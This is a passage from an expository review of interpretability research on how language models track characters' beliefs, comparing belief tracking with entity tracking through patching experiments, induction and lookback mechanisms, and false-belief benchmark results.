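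The jump also partly reflects how the researchers prompted the models. With four worked examples in the prompt, a 3-billion-parameter model reached 87% on the painter stories without depending on the order. The examples did not help it when a stated belief conflicted with reality, although they raised a 7-billion-parameter base model to 95% on that task. The smaller model may therefore have been able to use what Carol saw but unable to keep a belief separate from a conflicting fact.

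The CausalToM results are also evidence against a fixed threshold at 7 billion parameters. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct scored 95% without sentences about observation and 72% with them, while the slightly larger Llama-3-8B-Instruct scored only 35% and 9%. Training and the form of the task evidently matter as well as size.

### Longer stories and fitted subspaces

Both studies rely on a few short templates, so Prakash and colleagues repeated some of their experiments on BigToM, an existing set of more varied stories about true and false beliefs. In Llama-3-70B-Instruct, they found signs of the same steps at similar layers. For example, patching the final token at layers 33 to 51 changed which part of the story supplied the answer, compared with layers 34 to 52 in CausalToM. But the directions that carried the information were significantly different. The researchers call this evidence preliminary because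 they could not run all of their experiments on BigToM.

Another problem is that optimisation can find directions that produce a predicted answer even if the model does not normally use them in that way. Prakash and colleagues also used optimisation in Llama-3-70B-Instruct, training a filter on 80 examples to select the relevant part of each vector. Their main results do not depend on the filter, because patching the whole vector had the same effects. In the other two models, they patched only whole vectors.

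Steele and colleagues rely much more on the search. They cite Sutter and colleagues' warning that a sufficiently flexible mapping can make any network appear to carry out any algorithm. To reduce this risk, they restricted the search to linear subspaces, compared the results with random subspaces and tested predictions that the search had not been trained to satisfy. The experiment that erased the routers is especially useful because it inserts nothing from another prompt.

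The random baselines are necessary because even an arbitrary swap can change many answers. In one test in the companion paper, replacing a single random direction changed the answer to the expected colour 58% of the time. A direction chosen from the average difference between the two contexts did no better. An optimised direction reached 88%, which is 30 points above the random baseline.

The companion paper also shows that a subspace can control the colour a model reports without controlling what the model infers from that colour. Under the rule in the text, blue or green objects went to Anna and red or brown ones to Ben. In Qwen2.5-3B, one subspace completely controlled the reported colour but had no effect on the model's choice of recipient. Another subspace controlled the recipient and changed the reported colour only 32% of the time. The value slot in the belief experiments may likewise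 be only the part of the activations that the model uses to name the colour.

One of the controls also failed. Inserting a belief signal into a question already about belief should change nothing, but in the Qwen models it partly disrupted the answer. Steele and colleagues attribute this to slight differences between the inserted activations and those the model normally produces for such questions.

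Success on short templates is also weak evidence of success on longer chains of belief. *Beyond Belief Nesting* (You, Wang and colleagues, 2026) presents stories for questions such as where Mary thinks John thinks the ball is, a second-order question because it contains one belief inside another. Many earlier tests of this kind allowed a shortcut. If everyone watched the same last move, that move alone gave the answer, however many beliefs the question contained. In the new stories, each added belief depends on a different event.

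Four recent models, including GPT-6 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5, averaged 73.5% on first-order questions and 20.0% on fourth-order ones when they answered without extended reasoning. Twenty people who could not reread the stories scored 58.3% and 6.7%. With extended reasoning, the models reached 60.5% on fourth-order questions in the prose versions of the stories.

You et al. then tested two open models, Gemma 4 31B and Qwen3-32B, by stopping the question and answer tokens from attending to one paragraph of the story at a time. When the model had answered correctly, blocking the paragraph with the event that determined the answer made its answer more than 100,000 times less probable on average. Blocking other paragraphs had little effect. The models therefore seem to retrieve a specific event from longer stories too, but this experiment does not show whether they use ordering IDs to find it.

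Many of the errors came from retrieving the wrong event. On fourth-order questions, 75% of Gemma's wrong answers and 50% of Qwen3's would have been right for a question with fewer nested beliefs. Across all errors of this type, the paragraph that supported the simpler belief had the largest effect on the answer in 81% of cases for Gemma and 90% for Qwen3. Blocking the paragraph that described the event that should have decided the answer made almost no difference.

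## Whether belief tracking is a special case of entity tracking

Language models answer questions about beliefs with some of the same tools they use for boxes and their contents, including ordering IDs and attention heads that match and copy. It is tempting to conclude that working out who Mary thinks has the ball is just another case of working out who has it. The argument for this has four premises:

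- A model finds an object's holder by match-and-copy retrieval.
- A belief is a value that the model stores under a character and an object.
- The model retrieves a believed holder in the same way as an actual one.
- The model needs nothing further to answer a question about belief.

There is reasonable support for the idea that the model retrieves beliefs and facts by the same method. The claim that it needs nothing else to track beliefs is much harder to defend, and a formal comparison of the two tasks shows why.

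### Holders and believed holders

Number the gifts of the ball in the order in which they happen, and let r(i) be the recipient of gift i. If G is the set of all these gifts, the holder is the recipient of the latest one:

holder = r(max G)

Now let K be the set of gifts that a character witnessed or was told about. The person she believes has the ball is the recipient of the latest gift in that smaller set:

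believed holder = r(max(G ∩ K))

If she knows of no gift at all, the set is empty and the answer is "unknown".

In the story where Mary leaves before the second gift, G contains gifts 1 and 2, so Sue has the ball. Mary knows only about gift 1, so she believes John has it. A model that always names the recipient of the most recent gift will get the question about Mary's belief wrong, however well it tracks the ball.

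When a character knows about every gift, G ∩ K equals G and the two formulas give the same result. As tasks, then, ordinary holder tracking is a special case of belief tracking, which is the reverse of the thesis. A defender can reply that the thesis is about mechanisms, and that deleting the gifts Mary doesn't know about turns a belief question into an ordinary one. But the model would still have to identify which gifts to delete.

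Small changes to the story show what this involves. In every version below, Mary first gives the ball to John.

| What happens next | Gifts Mary knows about | Mary's belief | Holder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mary leaves. John gives the ball to Sue. | 1 | John | Sue |
| Mary stays. John gives the ball to Sue. | 1, 2 | Sue | Sue |
| Mary leaves. John gives the ball to Sue, then phones Mary and tells her. | 1, 2 | Sue | Sue |
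| Mary leaves. John gives the ball to Sue. Mary returns and watches Sue give it to Tom. | 1, 3 | Tom | Tom |
| Mary leaves. John gives the ball to Sue, who gives it back to him. | 1 | John | John |

A model could get the first version right by choosing the last gift before Mary left, but this rule fails when John phones her or when she comes back and sees another gift. In the last version, Mary's belief is true by luck, so a model that ignored her absence would also answer "John". This version therefore can't show whether the model tracks beliefs.

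The formula is still too simple for some stories. If John lies and tells Mary that he gave the ball to Tom, K would have to include a gift that never happened. And what Mary thinks John believes depends on which gifts she knows he knows about.

An attention head could follow the belief formula with only one change to its scores. Suppose John and Sue are the only candidates, and the gift to Sue scores 1 point more than the gift to John because it is more recent. Sue then gets 73% of the weight. For John to get 90% when the question is about Mary, something must lower Sue's score by about 3.2 points. The head could then match and copy as before, but the reduction depends on an earlier step that combines Mary's absence with the gift to Sue.

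### How much of the retrieval is shared

No one has traced how a model finds the current holder of a ball that passes between several people. The premise that it uses match-and-copy retrieval is easy to accept because almost any retrieval fits that description.

The premise about storage fits the binding lookback, in which the token "beer" carries the ordering IDs of Bob and his bottle. But Bob also filled the bottle, so the model may be storing who acted on what, which is enough to answer the belief question in these stories. A story with a bystander would distinguish tracking beliefs from tracking actions. If Ann watches Mary give John the ball and then leaves, she has a belief about the ball but neither gave nor received it, so an address built from the giver, the recipient and the ball would not include her.

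When the model reaches the question, the visibility lookback that Prakash and colleagues propose retrieves information about the observed character. The value slot that Steele and colleagues found does not mark its contents as a belief. So a model may often work out a character's belief at the question, from what she saw, without having stored it under her name.

The evidence that models retrieve beliefs and facts in the same way is better. In both the box task and the belief stories, patching a position signal makes the model output the item at the corresponding place in the original text. However, the box circuit comes from Llama-7B and the lookbacks come from other models. A more direct test would use a single model and patch the pointer from "The ball belongs to" into "Mary thinks the ball belongs to", in a story where the two answers depend on different acts of giving. If both prompts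 use the same kind of pointer, the patch should make the model name the actual holder.

In an undergraduate thesis, *A Mechanistic Investigation of Theory of Mind in Large Language Models*, Sahin (2026) tested Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct on prompts about a character whose belief was out of date and prompts about a photograph that no longer matched the scene. Sahin varied the belief, the state of the world and the correct answer separately. The same group of middle-layer heads tracked the difference between the belief or photograph and the current state of the world, and these heads affected the answer in both cases. A separate group in later layers retrieved the answer.

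A photograph has no mind, so this result counts against the idea that the model has special machinery for reasoning about other people. Its support for the thesis about entity tracking is less clear, because the middle-layer heads detect a mismatch between a representation and reality, and answering a plain question about who has the ball doesn't require that. To show that ordinary holder tracking also depends on these heads, an experimenter would need to ablate them in stories with no outdated belief or picture.

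Photographs are also an easier case for the formula. A photograph captures everything up to one moment and nothing later, so K is always an unbroken run of gifts starting with the first. Mary's K can have a gap, because she can miss the second gift and see the third. A head that compares "then" with "now" would therefore be enough for the photograph but not for Mary.

### A few parameters that affect beliefs and copying

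Wu, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Sensitivity Meets Sparsity*, looked for parameters that matter especially for theory-of-mind tasks. They estimated how much a small change to each parameter would increase the model's error on these tasks, selected the most sensitive parameters, and excluded those that also mattered most for general text. They then replaced each selected parameter with the average of the others in the same matrix. Changing about 0.001% of the parameters lowered the theory-of-mind scores, while changing random parameters had no such effect.

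In two of the tests' eight conditions, a character has a false belief, and in the other six she knows the truth, for example because she has looked inside the container. The average score fell by 6 to 23 percentage points in 13 of the 14 models that use rotary position encoding, and barely changed in the other one. In Jamba-1.5-Mini, which doesn't use rotary encoding, the average rose from 61.8% to 63.4%.

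Denghui Zhang, one of the researchers, says in a Stevens Institute of Technology announcement that the results suggest models use built-in patterns for tracking word positions to form internal "beliefs". This would fit the thesis, because word positions also matter for finding the latest gift. Changing the same parameters also made models worse at repeating a passage word for word, especially a long one. That result fits the thesis even better, because induction heads are best known for verbatim repetition.

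But the damage was too general to show that belief tracking and copying share a specific circuit. The change also lowered most models' scores on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning. Wu and colleagues trace the effect to the first token of the text, where many heads place their attention when no other token is useful, a pattern called an attention sink. After the change, more than 30% of the attention sinks in layer 10 of one model had shifted, so heads were bringing in information from the wrong tokens. This could harm almost any ability that relies on attention.

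In some models, another condition was affected more than the false-belief conditions. The instruction-trained version of Llama-3-8B rose from 87.5% to 96% on one false-belief condition and fell from 68% to 64% on the other. Its score for characters who had been told the truth about a moved object fell from 47% to 23%. Wu and colleagues also reported results for whichever number of changed parameters hurt the belief tasks most, which probably exaggerates the effect. The study is good evidence that these tasks depend on attention and position encoding working properly, but weak evidence about anything more specific.

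### Whether a lookback is a kind of induction

If belief tracking uses lookbacks, its relation to the induction circuit depends on how much lookbacks differ from induction. In a footnote, Prakash and colleagues write that a lookback "differs fundamentally" from an induction head because an induction circuit copies information about a token only to the next token, while a lookback copies the same information both to where the model stores the payload and to where it will later need the payload.

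In strict induction on "Mary Smith ... Mary", the second "Mary" itself supplies the query, so nothing has to be copied to it. In the binding lookback, by contrast, the colon at the end of the prompt doesn't identify Bob or his bottle, so attention has to copy their ordering IDs there. This copying lets a lookback work at a token that never occurred in the story.

However, the footnote does not distinguish all lookbacks from all forms of induction. In the variant of induction that Olsson and colleagues saw signs of in GPT-2, a head copies the position of the first "Mary" to the second "Mary", so information does move to the later occurrence.

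| Mechanism | What the key contains | What the query contains |
|---|---|---|
| Strict induction | "Mary", copied to "Smith" | "Mary", from the current token itself |
| Induction by position | The position of "Smith" itself | The position of the first "Mary", copied to the second |
| Binding lookback | The ordering IDs of Bob and the bottle, copied to "beer" | The same ordering IDs, copied to the colon |
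| Answer lookback | The ordering ID of "beer" itself | The same ordering ID, copied to the colon |

Only the binding lookback clearly needs both its address and its pointer to be copied from other tokens. In the answer lookback, the ordering ID is already at "beer" and only the pointer has to move, as in induction by position. The visibility lookback is similar, because its address stays at the sentence that says who can observe whom.

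Lookbacks also differ from strict induction because they match ordering IDs instead of words, and because one lookback can retrieve the pointer for the next, which is why patching the colon could produce "beer".

Lookbacks and induction heads both count as induction in the broad sense. The difference Prakash and colleagues describe is in how information reaches the query and the key, which the broad definition does not specify. A defender of the thesis can therefore say that models retrieve beliefs by induction, but only in this uninformative sense.

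### Working out what a character knows

The most direct challenge to the premise that the model needs nothing further comes from stories in which only the character's access to information changes. *Large Language Models Fail on Trivial Alterations to Theory-of-Mind Tasks* (Ullman, 2023) tested GPT-3.5, an early OpenAI model that had passed standard versions of the tasks. In one standard story, John puts a cat in a basket and leaves, and Mark moves it to a box. When asked where John thinks the cat is, GPT-3.5 correctly gave "basket" a probability of 98%.

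Ullman then made the containers transparent, so that John could see the cat when he returned. The model still gave the original container a probability of 94%. In another version, Mark phones John to say he will move the cat to the box, and John believes him. The answer should change to "box", but the model gave "basket" 97%. In a third version, Ullman asked about Mark, who had moved the cat himself, and the model gave "basket" 99%.

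The last two versions have minor flaws. The story with the phone call still says that John doesn't know what happened while he was away. The question about Mark follows a sentence saying that neither man knows what happened while they were away, which might suggest that someone else had moved the cat again.

A related test used a bag of popcorn labelled "chocolate". Even when Sam had filled the bag and written the label herself, the model assigned an 87% probability to her believing it contained chocolate. Ullman compares such failures to a machine that can answer 5 × 5 but not 213 × 261, which we would conclude had not learned to multiply, no matter how many easy questions it got right.

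In the formula, these changes mostly alter K and leave the cat's moves unchanged. A model that retrieves values well but determines K badly would fail in this way. In *Dissecting the Ullman Variations with a SCALPEL*, Pi, Vadaparty and Bergen (2024) changed the wording of the transparent-container task step by step to find out why models fail. They conclude that models often miss the common-sense inference that someone who sees a transparent container will recognise what is inside.

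Later models did better. The survey *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) reports that GPT-4 and similar models pass the original version of a false-belief test that asks what one character thinks another believes, but do not always pass when researchers reword or alter it.

A defender of the thesis can reply that working out K is itself a form of entity tracking. Mary sees a gift being given if she is in the room at the time, and a model can track her location as it would a cat's. This works for simple stories about leaving and returning, but the model has to track where Mary was at the time of each gift, not just her latest location. Her location also doesn't settle whether she could see through the container, read the label or trust the caller. These are facts about how people learn things, and tracking who has what does not provide them.

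The routers that Steele and colleagues found select between belief and reality, which is another extra step that retrieval alone does not perform. The thesis is easier to defend here, because factual questions about the same texts also depended on a router. The selection step therefore gives little reason to posit a separate faculty for beliefs.

### Late success on false beliefs

If belief tracking needed only a copying circuit, we might expect it to appear soon after that circuit. *Developmental Trajectories of Situation Modeling and Mentalizing in Transformer Language Models* (Rivière, Jones and Trott, 2026) tested OLMo 2 and Pythia models, saved at different points in training, on 192 short passages from an earlier study. In one passage, David puts wine in the garage, and Marta moves it to the fridge, either while he watches or while he is out. The model then completes "David thinks the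 wine is in the" or "David goes to get the wine from the". The passages mention each location twice and vary which one comes last, so a preference for recent words gives no overall advantage.

Only the OLMo 2 models with 7 billion and 13 billion parameters rose above chance overall, late in the first stage of training. The OLMo 2 model with 1 billion parameters did not, although it was trained on 4 trillion tokens. The Pythia models, which had up to 12 billion parameters and were trained on 299 billion tokens, stayed at chance. The models that succeeded were both large enough and trained on enough text.

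Pythia failed the belief task even though it was trained on about 60 times as many tokens as Olsson and colleagues' models needed to form induction heads. This comparison is rough because the figures come from different models, but Baherwani and colleagues found reliable copying in much smaller Pythia models by the end of training.

Kouwenhoven, van der Meer and van Duijn (2026), in *Traces of Social Competence in Large Language Models*, found a similar delay within OLMo 2. The model scored above 80% on a grammar test after 0.05% of its training data, but needed 12.5% of the data, 250 times as much, to do better than chance on false beliefs.

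Belief tracking also seems separate from ordinary tracking in Pythia's results. The 12-billion-parameter Pythia did well on Drożdż and Heilbron's stories about where objects end up. In Rivière and colleagues' passages, a Pythia model of the same size chose the original location in 34% of cases when David had missed the move and 36% when he had watched it, averaged over training, so what David saw made essentially no difference. We can't compare the two results directly, because the tests used different stories and these averages include early versions of the model. Still, it seems that a model can be fairly good at tracking objects while ignoring who saw them move.

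This is a problem for the claim that nothing further is needed, but it doesn't show that belief tracking uses a separate mechanism. A task that combines several steps often becomes possible later than the individual steps, even if it needs no additional mechanism. Rivière and colleagues also asked the 13-billion-parameter OLMo 2 where an object was at the start and end of each story. Accuracy on these questions generally improved earlier and reached a higher level than accuracy on false beliefs, as we would expect if the model's answers about beliefs build on its ability to track objects.

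Other answers fit this picture less well. The model could identify who had moved the object to its final location, but when asked who had originally put it in place, it kept favoring the person who moved it later. Rewording the questions to be almost identical did not remove the error. A model that worked out David's belief from a full record of events should also be able to identify David as the person who put the wine in the garage.

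Success also varies greatly between models. Trott, Taylor and colleagues (2026), in *Language Statistics and False Belief Reasoning*, gave the same passages to 41 open models and found that the character's knowledge had a reliable effect in 14 of them. The models were right 56.4% of the time on average and the best models 74.5%, compared with 82.7% for people. Accuracy rose by about 8 percentage points with a tenfold increase in parameters. These models had at most 32 billion parameters, and the frontier models that You and colleagues tested did better than people on harder stories, so the low scores are evidence of how the ability develops rather than of its upper limit.

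### The effect of the word "thinks"

A model that followed the belief formula would give the same answer whether the passage ended with "David thinks the wine is in the" or "David goes to get the wine from the". Kouwenhoven and colleagues tested 17 open models and found that the word "thinks" improved their answers about false beliefs and worsened their answers about true ones.

Their results for OLMo 2 at the end of its main training show how large the effect can be. The table converts their accuracy figures into how often each model chose the original location. Ideally, a model would choose it 100% of the time when the character missed the move and 0% of the time when he saw it. Each figure is based on 48 passages.

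| Parameters | "Goes to get", missed the move | "Goes to get", saw the move | "Thinks", missed the move | "Thinks", saw the move |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 25% | 23% | 29% | 25% |
| 7 billion | 4% | 0% | 56% | 31% |
| 13 billion | 54% | 10% | 94% | 81% |
| 32 billion | 83% | 25% | 98% | 65% |

With "thinks", the 13-billion-parameter model was 94% accurate on false beliefs. But it also chose the original location 81% of the time when the character had watched the object move, so what the character saw changed how often it chose that location by only 13 percentage points. With "goes to get", the difference was 44 points, although accuracy on false beliefs was only 54%. A test that used only false beliefs and the word "thinks" would badly overstate how well this model tracks what people know.

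With either wording, the 32-billion-parameter model was more sensitive to what the character saw, so the verb is not the whole explanation. Training models to follow instructions reduced the problem with "goes to get", but further training for reasoning made it worse.

Kouwenhoven and colleagues then tested whether the model represents this difference in wording in a way that affects its answers. In the instruction-trained OLMo 2 with 7 billion parameters, they averaged the difference between activations for the two wordings. For each of the 12 basic scenarios, they calculated this vector from the other 11, so it could not contain that scenario's answer. In layers 10 to 12, adding the vector to the "goes to get" passages improved answers about false beliefs and worsened answers about true ones. Subtracting it from the "thinks" passages had the opposite effect.

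The vector seems to push the model towards the original location regardless of what the character saw. The signal Steele and colleagues found instead made the model output the character's believed colour. If "thinks" only made the model retrieve David's belief, it would make "fridge" more likely when David had watched Marta put the wine there.

The same word can also lead a model to answer wrongly about the person who moved the object. When Rivière and colleagues changed the name in the final sentence from David to Marta, the 13-billion-parameter OLMo 2 tended to answer that Marta thinks the wine is still in the garage. This repeats Ullman's question about Mark, without the sentence about what the characters don't know. The answers were also worse when David had missed the move, although his knowledge has no bearing on Marta's. Marta knows about every move, so tracking her belief should be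 easy because it coincides with ordinary tracking.

The errors are easier to explain by a learned association than by a separate faculty for beliefs, which, like entity tracking, would be expected to answer correctly about Marta. People often write "he thinks" when he is wrong, or when they aren't sure he is right, and "he knows" otherwise. A model trained on such text could learn that the word "thinks" makes the original location more likely. This shallow cue gives the right answer in a standard false-belief story.

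People show the same bias. Trott and colleagues analysed answers from 613 people and found that "thinks" made them more likely to choose the original location. The size of the effect was near the middle of the range for the models. What the character had seen affected people's answers much more than any model's. So someone can be swayed by the verb and still track beliefs well, and a better measure is how much the answer changes when only the character's knowledge changes.
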